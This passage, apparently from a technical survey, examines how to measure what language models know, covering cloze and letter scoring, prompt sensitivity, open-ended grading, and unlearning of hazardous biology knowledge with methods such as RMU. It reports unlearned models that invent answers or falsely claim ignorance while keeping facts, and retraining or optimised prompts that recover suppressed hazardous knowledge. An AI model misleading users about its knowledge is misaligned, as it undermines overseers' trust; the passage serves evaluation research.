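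Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tried a version of the correction on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, with a neutral text suited to each task. At every model size, it scored best or tied for best on more of their 16 test sets than any other method. But its effect varied greatly, even between two sets of school science questions. On OpenBookQA, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with raw totals, 43.8% with per-token averages and 58.0% with the correction. On ARC-Easy, the order was reversed, with scores of 73.5%, 67.0% and 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases. If so, their high probability in any context would be a useful clue, which the correction removes.

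Gu and colleagues compared four ways of scoring answers on 15 base models. On MMLU, the correction did best for eight models and per-character averaging did best for the other seven. They adopted per-character averaging for MMLU because it takes less computation, and kept the correction for tests whose answers contain words a model would rarely produce. Specialised biology answers often contain such words, so the correction might also suit a hazardous-knowledge test.

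The correction can also penalise right answers. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) note in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the corrected score is artificially low for an answer that fits many questions. Iron, for example, is the right answer to many questions about metals, and the correction would lower its score on all of them.

In experiments on framing, subtracting the neutral score could help separate knowledge of a fact from general familiarity with its subject. A model trained on thousands of documents about gallium may assign the word "gallium" a higher probability after any question about metals, whether or not it has learned gallium's melting point. The correction removes some of that effect.

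### Several wordings for one answer

A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, not just the options listed in a multiple-choice question. Holtzman and colleagues call the resulting problem surface form competition. Their example is a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub". Any probability that goes to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", so a worse option such as "puddle" can score higher.

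This kind of competition can make a cloze test's result depend on how the training text framed a fact. Suppose a manual gives gallium's melting point as 30 °C and a warning gives it as 86 °F, which is the same temperature. A model trained on the warning may put most of its probability on "86 °F" and very little on "30 °C". If the test's only correct option is "30 °C", the model could get the question wrong even though it learned the fact.

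Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition cannot have changed a result. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities of the two highest-scoring candidates and *m* the total probability of all the candidates. The winner is safe if

1 − *m* < *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>,

because the runner-up would still lose if all the remaining probability belonged to other wordings of it. In the gallium example the candidates share 14.1%, which leaves 85.9% for other texts, while iron leads by only 4.1 points. Other wordings of gallium could easily account for its defeat. If the model had given 60% to one candidate and 30% to the other, the remaining 10% could not have overturned the lead of 30 points.

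Listing the options in the prompt and adding a few solved examples can shrink the remainder. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, with two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-tuned models. But a test that lists the options is no longer a cloze test. Listing them also sometimes made base models less accurate, so it is a poor remedy for those models.

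Holtzman and colleagues removed the competition by swapping the question and the answer. One of their examples offers two reasons why a bar closed: it was crowded, or it was 3 AM. Normally the software scores each reason as a continuation of "The bar closed because". In the swapped version, it scores "the bar closed" after each reason, so the scored text stays the same. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered that answer's log-likelihood from about −16 to about −20 in the normal order, but made almost no difference in the swapped one.

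They conclude that raw totals do badly mainly because of competition. Their results on the full set of such questions support this less clearly than the example does. Swapping raised the raw score for four of the eight model sizes, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. The swapped sentences read less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

Hongler and colleagues describe another test that scores the same text twice. It measures the log-likelihood of a statement after a prefix announcing a true statement and again after a prefix announcing a false one, then subtracts the second score from the first. A positive difference counts as "true". The statement's length and the rarity of its words affect both scores, so their effects largely cancel.

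### A cloze version of WMDP's biology questions

O'Brien and colleagues made a cloze version of WMDP's biology questions, which hides the answer options from the model. Before each question, they put a short instruction to complete the biology questions correctly. They ran the model four times per question, once for each possible answer, and corrected each answer's log-likelihood for length. They counted the answer with the highest score as the model's choice.

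Some questions depend on their options. If a question asks which of these metals has the lowest melting point, and the options are gallium, tin, copper and iron, the answer is gallium, but someone who couldn't see the options might reasonably say mercury. An option such as "all of the above" also means nothing without the others. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find such questions and excluded 197 of the 1,273, which left 1,076. On a set of that size, someone guessing at random would usually score within 2.6 percentage points of 25%.

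The robust subset drops 405 questions to deal with shortcuts. The cloze subset excludes only 197, so it keeps at least 208 of those 405, but it hides the options. This prevents a model from noticing that one option is longer or more detailed than the rest, but long answers might still score higher. The later tokens in a long answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the average, and the right answer in WMDP is often the longest. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze subset, which suggests that this effect was small.

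As with option letters, a tendency to refuse would distort the result only if it changed the order of the four candidates.

### Option letters and cloze scoring compared

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared cloze scoring with option letters on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama and Mistral families. The models had between 0.6 billion and 24 billion parameters, and half were base models. The table gives the average accuracy over all 22 with no solved examples in the prompt. For the cloze scores, they used per-token averages.

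| Test | Task | Chance | Option letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | about 25% | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | about 25% | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 25% | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts with reasoning | 25% | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday objects and situations | 20% | 69.4% | 39.7% |
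| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 25% | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Choosing how to do a physical task | 50% | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 50% | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The models did better with letters on the five tests that ask questions, and better with cloze scoring on the three that involve completing text. Lee and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text but not to compare a list of options. Some question tests also include options such as "none of the above", which cloze scoring can't handle.

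Adding solved examples to the prompt can raise scores considerably. Without any, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 29.2% on HellaSwag when answering with letters, close to chance. A single example raised this to 84.5%, well above its cloze score of 76.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a single example raised the same model's cloze score from 31.1% to 70.8%. One example can hardly have taught the model that much about everyday objects, so it must mostly have shown it what kind of text should come next. The cloze prompts that Lee and colleagues print start with the bare question and have no "Answer:" cue after it, which may be why the scores without examples were so low.

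The better format also depends on the strength of the model. With five examples, Llama-3.2-1B did better with cloze scoring on all eight tests. Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct did better with letters on all eight, even without examples. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in older base models. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of their 15 models were close to chance with letters but above it with cloze scoring. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. A low cloze score is therefore weak evidence that a strong model lacks the facts.

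Under the OLMES standard, researchers run both the letter and cloze formats and report the better score. This works well for ranking models of different strengths, but can mislead an experimenter who wants to know how a change in the training text affected a model. If the change damaged the model's ability to choose letters, the experimenter could end up comparing the original model's letter score with the changed model's cloze score. Reporting both scores for both models avoids this.

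Of the eight tests, MMLU comes closest to testing specialised knowledge. In the averages above, the models scored 38.6 points above chance when scored by answer letter, but only 15.1 points above chance with cloze scoring. Part of that difference may reflect shortcuts in the options rather than knowledge, but the smaller margin still makes small effects harder to measure. A model that scored 40% on the 1,076 cloze questions would have a sampling error of about ±3 points, a fifth of its margin above chance.

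Lee and colleagues then tried choosing a format for each question. Hand-written rules lowered scores on most tests. A classifier trained on the models' own results seemed to help a great deal, raising Qwen3-0.6B's score on WinoGrande from about 53% to 81.2%. But they describe the classifier's input as including the position of the answer. If they mean the right answer, the classifier could have learned to choose whichever format tended to produce it, so this gain is not good evidence that the model knew more than either format had shown.

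### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Researchers have known since the first large likelihood tests of factual knowledge that a prompt's wording affects the score. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, a collection of statements with a missing word, such as a person's place of birth. They wrote one sentence pattern by hand for each type of fact and recorded which word the model gave the highest probability in the gap. A model could fail on a birthplace it had learned if that pattern was rare in its training text.

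Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, argued that the score from any one prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. They collected alternative prompts from text and by automatic paraphrasing, then combined the answers. Accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% to 39.6%. The models were the same, so the original prompts had missed facts that better prompts could elicit.

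*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording changes. Its dataset, ParaRel, has 328 patterns covering 38 types of fact. For each fact, the paper compared the model's answers to pairs of patterns with the same meaning. Consistency was poor in every model tested, though it varied greatly between types of fact.

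The models in these studies are now very old, but GPT-3 was still sensitive to wording in 2021, at least on a task that didn't test facts. Holtzman and colleagues had it judge whether short texts were positive or negative, using 15 different prompts. The largest version averaged 72.5% accuracy with raw totals, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points between prompts. The correction for neutral context raised the average to 74.8% but left a standard deviation of 14.0 points.

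Later results suggest that small rewordings now matter less. Gu and colleagues found that scores under their standard stayed stable after small changes to the wording or the solved examples, although they expect unnatural prompts to have larger effects. This stability fits Calderon and colleagues' result for rephrased questions about Wikipedia facts.

A model's average score can stay the same across wordings even when its answers to individual questions change. If a new wording makes it get 10% of the facts wrong that it previously got right, and a different 10% right that it previously got wrong, the average doesn't move. Testing whether a model knows a particular fact therefore requires comparing its answers about that fact across wordings, as Elazar and colleagues did.

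### Agreement across prompt framings

An experimenter can test one fact with several differently framed prompts. For gallium, these could be a casting instruction, a safety warning, a sentence from a history of chemistry and a plain question. Each prompt would stop just before the temperature, and the software would score the same four temperatures after each one.

Suppose model A learned the melting point from an instruction and model B learned it from a warning. If A does better only on the instruction prompt and B only on the warning prompt, familiar wording is probably helping each model. If both choose 30 °C after all four prompts, neither depends on a single phrase to recall the fact. If A does better on every prompt, it seems to have learned the fact more firmly, but perhaps because its training text repeated the number more often rather than because the text was an instruction.

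A model might choose 30 °C in all four prompts without knowing gallium's melting point. It might choose the number only because it is common in text about temperatures. To check this, the experimenter can replace gallium with tin in each prompt, keep the same four temperatures and see whether the model switches to 232 °C. The prompts also share the words "gallium" and "melts", so a model could pass all of them by associating those words with the number. Such a model might still be unable to name the metal when given the temperature, or to explain why a gallium teaspoon disappears in hot tea.

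Failure on every prompt is also hard to interpret, because a prompt that nobody tried might have succeeded. Jiang and colleagues' lower bound therefore applies to any finite set of prompts. Still, failing four varied prompts is stronger evidence of ignorance than failing one, especially if the model passes similar prompts about metals that its training text certainly covered.

The rule for combining the prompts can affect the result more than the prompts themselves. If the experimenter counts a fact as known when the model answers correctly on any of four prompts, a model guessing independently each time would pass 68% of the questions. If it must answer correctly on all four, it would pass only 0.4%, but a model that knows a fact would fail if one awkwardly worded prompt led it to a wrong answer. Hongler and colleagues suggest averaging the difference in log-likelihood over several paraphrases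 as a compromise. An experimenter who prefers the single best prompt should choose it using a separate set of questions, since the highest of many scores will partly reflect luck.

### Loss on domain text

Likelihoods can also measure a model's command of a whole subject without test questions. The usual measure is the loss, the negative average log-likelihood per token. A lower loss on a collection of biology papers means that the model predicts their text better. The papers must not have been in the model's training data, or a low loss may mean only that it has memorised them.

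Loss uses every token, so it can detect differences too small to show up in a thousand questions. It needs no lists of wrong answers, and researchers can compute it for a model too weak to answer anything. Hongler and colleagues describe a direct comparison that subtracts one model's log-likelihood for a text from another's. The two models could be earlier and later checkpoints from the same training run.

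Loss per token is hard to compare between unrelated models because their tokenizers may differ. Shi and colleagues' tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, fits 26% more English web text into each token than the existing tokenizer o200k_base. If two models gave a text the same total log-likelihood, the one using the new tokenizer would have a 26% higher loss per token because it divides the total by fewer tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves this, as it does in cloze tests.

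Loss on a text is a poor measure of whether a model knows a particular fact, because most of the tokens depend more on grammar, vocabulary and the conventions of the document type than on any one fact. A model trained on manuals learns to expect numbered steps and commands, so it will predict a new manual better than a model trained on warnings, even if both know the same facts.

A hypothetical instruction of 30 tokens, one of which gives gallium's melting point, shows how large this effect can be. Model A learned the fact from manuals, model B learned it from warnings, and model C was trained on manuals that never mentioned it. A and B both give the correct number a probability of 50%, while C gives it 5%. On each of the other 29 tokens, A and C assign a probability 10% higher than B does.

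C's log-likelihood is about 2.3 lower than A's because C hasn't learned the number. Unfamiliar style lowers B's log-likelihood by only about 0.1 per token, but this adds up to about 2.8 over 29 tokens. The test would therefore rank C, which hasn't learned the melting point, above B, which has. If the experimenter used a warning as the test text, B would benefit from the familiar style instead.

Scoring only the token that gives the number would remove most of this effect. Scoring two copies of the text, one with the correct temperature and one with a wrong temperature, and subtracting the results would also work, because the style is identical in both up to the number. Either change would make the measure close to a cloze test, so it would also need carefully chosen wrong answers and prompts in several framings.

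## Open-ended answers and elicitation

Multiple-choice and cloze tests depend on answers that somebody wrote in advance. In an open-ended test, the model has to write the answer itself, such as the temperature at which gallium melts. Hundreds of temperatures are plausible, so a correct answer is much stronger evidence that the model knows the fact than a correct choice from four options.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question, then tested it on new lists of options. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. Before this training, it had scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that can see the question may not rely on cues in the options,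 but training on some lists of options evidently teaches cues that work on others.

Free answers remove these cues but introduce other problems. A model may refuse to answer, and base models do not reliably respond to a question with an answer in a usable form. A grader must then judge each answer and can mistake a fluent wrong one for a correct one. Many existing multiple-choice questions also depend on their answer options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their material when they kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single correct answer.

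### Sorting the replies

Suppose a tester asks several models for gallium's melting point. The replies might look like this:

| Reply | Code | Evidence about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 °C, or 86 °F. | Correct | The model probably holds it |
| Gallium melts at 232 °C. | Wrong | The model failed to recall it this time |
| I can't help with melting metals. | Refused | None |
| I don't know. | Claimed ignorance | Weak, since the claim may be false |
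| It melts at quite a low temperature. | Vague | Unclear |
| The same symbol, repeated for a page. | Unusable | None, but the model may be damaged |

Published studies often merge these codes. Chandak and colleagues' grader checks only whether a reply agrees with the right answer, so a refusal counts as a mistake. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) combine refusals and admissions of uncertainty into a single rejection rate. This rate suits their aim of finding out whether models mislead users about what they know, but it is less suitable for a test of knowledge.

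Keeping the codes separate lets a tester set lower and upper bounds on how much the model knows. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, refuses 30 and claims ignorance on 10, its accuracy is 40% over all the questions and 67% over those it tried to answer. If lucky guesses are rare, it knows at least 40 of the answers. It could know as many as 80 if it was withholding the answer each time it refused or claimed ignorance, and more if some of its mistakes were failures of recall.

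Some replies are hard to classify as either refusals or failures. When Meta tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on hacking contests, the model sometimes described a general strategy without carrying out any of the steps, which Meta calls a "soft refusal". The model solved none of the hardest challenges, and Meta says soft refusals may have contributed. A grader who counts these replies as failures will underestimate a model that could have completed the task, but counting them as refusals may credit a model with ability it lacks.

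### Matching answers to a reference

Human experts are slow and expensive graders, so most large studies use another language model to grade replies. The grader can either judge for itself whether a reply is correct, or receive the right answer and judge only whether the reply means the same thing. Chandak and colleagues call the second method answer matching. It demands much less of the grader. For a question about gallium's melting point, for example, the grader only has to recognize that 86 °F and 30 °C are the same temperature.

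They measured each method's agreement with the truth using Scott's π, which allows for agreement by luck:

π = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of replies on which two graders agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two graders each mark half of the replies as correct and agree on 95% of them, π is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.9.

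A program can check whether a free-form answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The table shows how well other methods of grading Qwen2.5-7B agreed with that program.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Options shown and judged one at a time | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the right answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against the right answer | 0.97 |
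| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the right answer | 0.98 |

A grader with 1.7 billion parameters that had the right answer did far better than one with 671 billion that didn't. The very low figure for cloze scoring is weak evidence of how it would do on tests of simple facts, because these problems require several steps of working, which a cloze test doesn't let the model write out.

Chandak and colleagues graded by hand four leading models' replies to questions in ordinary language. They compared grader models with the human graders on 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Recent models that checked replies against the right answer agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. When leading models judged without the right answer, over 80% of their errors came from accepting a wrong reply. A model that invents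 convincing details would therefore seem to know more than it does.

On the GPQA-Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20% when models had to write their own answers, and the best model tested got 60%. Some of that fall must come from losing the cues in the options. But producing an answer is also harder than recognising one, as Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions about Wikipedia facts. A model that recognises 30 °C in a list but can't produce it still holds some information about gallium. Because seeing the options helps a model answer, a multiple-choice score overstates its knowledge, and an open-ended score can understate it.

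Answer matching works best when a question has one right answer. If several different answers are right, the tester must list them all, because a correct reply missing from the list will count as wrong. A model might also get credit by hedging, for example by replying that gallium melts at 30 °C or perhaps 232 °C. Chandak and colleagues did not test how easily a model could exploit their graders this way.

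### Expert benchmarks

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, most of which include images, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions, though Meta gives 22.0% for the same baseline.

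In the version Meta used, the model must select exactly the right set of options. Five options allow 31 selections, so guessing would rarely succeed. This format is closer to a free answer than ordinary multiple choice is, but the model can still use cues in the options.

BioLP-Bench is fully open-ended. It gives the model a common laboratory procedure containing a mistake that would ruin the experiment, along with changes that make no difference, and asks it to find the mistake. Another language model grades the reply. Meta's May 2026 report lets the two tests be compared with WMDP on the same four models (percentages):

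| Model | WMDP biology | Virology Capabilities Test, text only | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 23.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 25.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 25.0 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP but 9 points apart on BioLP-Bench, where the sampling error on each score is about 3 points. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b reasons at length before it replies. If so, the harder tests measure both which facts a model has and how well it uses them. That makes them more relevant to misuse, but less useful for finding out what a model learned from a particular set of documents. A small base model would probably fail nearly every question whether or not its training text had covered the subject.

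### Elicitation gives a lower bound

Because a base model may continue a question with more questions, testers usually give it a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the question. The prompt might give the melting points of tin, copper and iron on three matching lines, then start a fourth with gallium, so that the most probable continuation is a temperature. The examples also make a refusal less likely, because none of them contains one.

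The examples must not give away the answer. If all three metals melted below 50 °C, a model that had learned nothing about gallium would have a good chance of guessing close to 30 °C. The examples also have their own framing, so an experimenter comparing a model trained on manuals with one trained on warnings should vary the style of both the examples and the question.

Chat models can need stronger measures because refusals can hide what they know. A developer can train a separate version not to refuse and test that one. Meta did not do this for Code World Model. In its May 2026 report, Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, and it left such retraining to future work. This probably had little effect on the comparison, since even gpt-oss-120b refused only 3–4% of the questions in two private biology tests. Such retraining matters much more for a model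 such as Muse Spark Contemplating, which reliably refuses hazardous requests.

Elicitation methods, like the prompts in a likelihood test, give only a lower bound on what a model knows. Suppose a model gives gallium's melting point correctly in 5% of its replies. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. More attempts would raise the chance of a correct answer, but they would also raise it for a model that is guessing. A model that picked at random from 50 plausible temperatures would have a 33% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. A tester who counts any success as knowledge therefore needs a comparison, such as a similar model that never saw the fact.

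Even the lower bound on what the model knows holds only if the elicitation methods haven't supplied the answer. Further training can supply a great deal of information, but prompts can supply very little unless someone has optimised them for the purpose.

### Unlearned models and RMU

An unlearned model has been changed after training so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Such models are the main case in which a low score may reflect suppression. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, describes a family of methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged and instead alter its input, activations or output while it runs. These methods clearly remove no knowledge, so a model may fail every question even though the facts are still stored in its parameters.

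Other methods do change the parameters. Li and colleagues released one of the best known, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with WMDP. It uses a collection of hazardous documents and a collection of ordinary text, and adjusts the model to reduce

*L* = average over hazardous text of ‖*M*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖*M*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *M*<sub>old</sub>(*t*)‖².

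Here *M*(*t*) is the activations in one layer of the model as it reads token *t*, before or after the change, and **u** is a fixed random direction. The constant *c* sets how large the new activations should be, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards large, meaningless values that the later layers cannot process properly. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

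The table gives the scores before and after RMU as percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

In biology, the above-chance share is between 11% and 18%. Average scores on MMLU barely changed, but Zephyr-7B did much worse on the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones, virology and computer security. RMU evidently affected harmless knowledge of those subjects too.

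Li and colleagues had some evidence that the facts were gone. Classifiers trained on the activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack, tried on just two questions, quickly succeeded against the original Yi-34B but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after seven hours. However, Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

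Later work supports that suspicion. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a result from an earlier study led by Jakub Łucki. Unlearning with RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. A very small amount of further training, on material outside the set to be forgotten, raised it to 62.4%. That little text could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions.

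### Forgetting in one format

The effect of unlearning can also depend on the form of the prompt. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models unlearn facts about 200 famous people, such as the year of Stephen King's birth. One method trained the model to answer questions about a person with a refusal or "I don't know". This mostly taught the model how to respond to a certain kind of question. It lowered the probability of the right answer by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% for multiple choice.

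Another method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the chosen text less probable. It cut the probability of the right answer by 49% in fill-in-the-blank sentences but by only 20% in multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues think this is because the training suppressed the answer itself, such as "1947", but not the letter that stands for it in a list of options.

In these experiments, multiple-choice questions reveal knowledge that open questions miss. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP and found that multiple-choice scores often overstated how well unlearning had worked and hid damage to the model's ability to write. Which format gives the higher estimate of knowledge seems to depend on the method. Refusal training acts on what a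 model writes, so the model can still choose the correct option letter. A method that disrupts the choice of letters could affect written answers less.

An attempt to recover forgotten knowledge may also work better against some unlearning methods than others. Fan and colleagues found that methods like gradient ascent generally held up better against further training on the forgotten subject, while RMU and its relatives held up better against further training on unrelated tasks. Passing one of these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model would pass the other.

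### Whether unlearned models admit ignorance

A model that has really lost a fact could reasonably answer that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues tested whether unlearned models do this. One example concerns Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew because of the risk to the heart. A model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, while one unlearned with NPO, a more stable relative of gradient ascent, produced repeated, meaningless tokens.

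The ReVa paper put WMDP's biology questions to the models in open-ended form and counted how many each model declined, by refusing or admitting uncertainty. It then asked each model a follow-up question about every question it had declined. In the table, BLUR is another method that scrambles activations, and ReVa is the paper's own addition to such methods.

| Model | Declined at first | Declined both times |
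|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

RMU lowered the multiple-choice score to near chance, yet the model declined even fewer questions than before. It apparently kept answering, but incorrectly. Training the model to say "I don't know" made it decline more often, but on the second attempt it declined only about 40% of those questions again.

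A model can also claim not to know facts that it knows. When Gu and colleagues trained an otherwise ordinary model to say "I don't know" about the subject, it declined to answer many open-ended questions but kept a high multiple-choice score. They call this masked knowledge. Someone who counted its replies as evidence of ignorance would have concluded that the training had removed the facts.

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option also proved unreliable. Models trained with gradient ascent or similar methods often chose it, but they chose the fifth option about as often when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with a sentence about liking the weather in California. The models were mostly avoiding the four original positions. When the added option appeared at a random position in the list, an NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time.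 Random guessing among five options would give 20%.

ReVa moves the model's activations on hazardous biology text towards a pattern associated with declining to answer. This makes the model much less likely to mislead a user. But because the training directly produces the high rates of declining, those rates don't show that the model can tell which facts it has lost. A model that still held the facts could learn to give the same replies.

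### Recovery by retraining on other facts

Training can bring back a hidden fact, but it can also teach the fact afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If history had gone the other way and the training text had said 1949, the model's parameters after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols, removal is complete if

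*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the right answer, θ is the model's parameters before unlearning, *U*(θ) is the parameters afterwards and *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly calculate how much information about unlearned facts remains in a large model's parameters, so researchers estimated it by experiment. They collected facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man was released (1980). They applied an unlearning method to all of the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If a model retrained on the king's accession can then date Pac-Man correctly, the date must still have been in its parameters, and retraining must have undone a general tendency to withhold such facts.

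Deeb and Roger tried this on dates, on MMLU and on a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. The unlearning methods they tested were RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent. When unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge, retraining always recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

That figure is a ratio of raw scores. If the original model scored 70%, the ratio of above-chance scores would be 81%, so most of the information had survived.

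Shortcuts are a more serious concern for the WMDP questions. Retraining used the multiple-choice format, and practice on some of the questions could have taught the model that the longest option is usually right. But recovery was also nearly complete on the dates, where option length can't explain it because every option is a four-digit year.

To make sure retraining could not teach the held-out facts, Deeb and Roger also used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on the others, not far above chance. They then taught a model all the birthdays and used three methods to try to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. For a model that had originally scored close to 100%, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, so these two methods may have removed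 most of what the model had learned. Deeb and Roger suspect facts added in a short extra round of training are easier to erase than facts from pretraining.

In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining did seem to recover the information, because a few names appeared twice with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the effect disappeared for two of the three methods, which shows how much the test depends on preparing the facts carefully.

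They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model a set of birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, which left the stored information in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining the model on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret than a success, because a method might have hidden each fact in a different way, and training the model on some facts would then not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can show that information survived but cannot guarantee that it is gone.

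### The dispute over added information

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests of unlearning may put information into the model and then count it as recovered. They did not repeat Deeb and Roger's experiments, but they tried a similar kind of retraining on a small model, Phi-1.5, using multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before this data did, so it could not have read about any of the authors. Training on some of the questions still significantly improved its score on others.

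Chandak and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen. If the wrong options differ from the right ones in some regular way, a model can learn the pattern from one set of questions and use it on the next. Answers could also leak directly, because the set has ten questions for each author, and training on one could help the model answer another about the same person unless the experimenters kept both in training or both in testing. In either case, a higher score after retraining does not by itself prove that the model had hidden knowledge.

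Prompts optimised by a computer program may have the same problem. Łucki and colleagues raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55% by adding such a prompt before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that the prompt could carry about 1,500 bits of information, and that specifying the right answers to that share of the questions would take about 1,430, so in principle the prompt could have contained the answers.

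This shows only that the text had enough room for the answers. The program that produced the text had worked from fewer than ten questions, so it had no obvious source for the answers to the other thousand or more. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, used it to produce an optimised text, and added that text to the questions they gave the original model. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some information about the answers may have passed through the text. But the original model was small and had a modest score, and the text might only have made it better at choosing option letters. An optimised text from a model that had not memorised the questions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

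Their evidence on answer formats is more convincing. With an optimised text, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Similarly, further training restored scores based on option letters but not scores based on the probability of each answer's wording, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. In another comparison, NPO made the right answers harder to obtain in some reply formats and easier in others. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report results in several formats and state how much information their methods could have added.

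Their argument most weakens claims of recovery based on long optimised prompts or extensive training on similar questions. It is weaker against the near-complete recovery after very brief training, which Feng and colleagues themselves regard as a sign of weak unlearning. The recovery of historical dates also seems hard to explain by cues in the answer options, although Deeb and Roger had no comparison model that had never learned those dates.

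A model that never learned the facts would provide the missing comparison. If the same retraining raised its score as much as it raised the unlearned model's, both models would be learning the answers or the cues from the retraining. If only the unlearned model improved, the facts must have survived in its parameters. This comparison is easier with invented facts, because no existing model knows them. For real facts, researchers need a model whose pretraining text left them out.

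## Linear probes of internal activations

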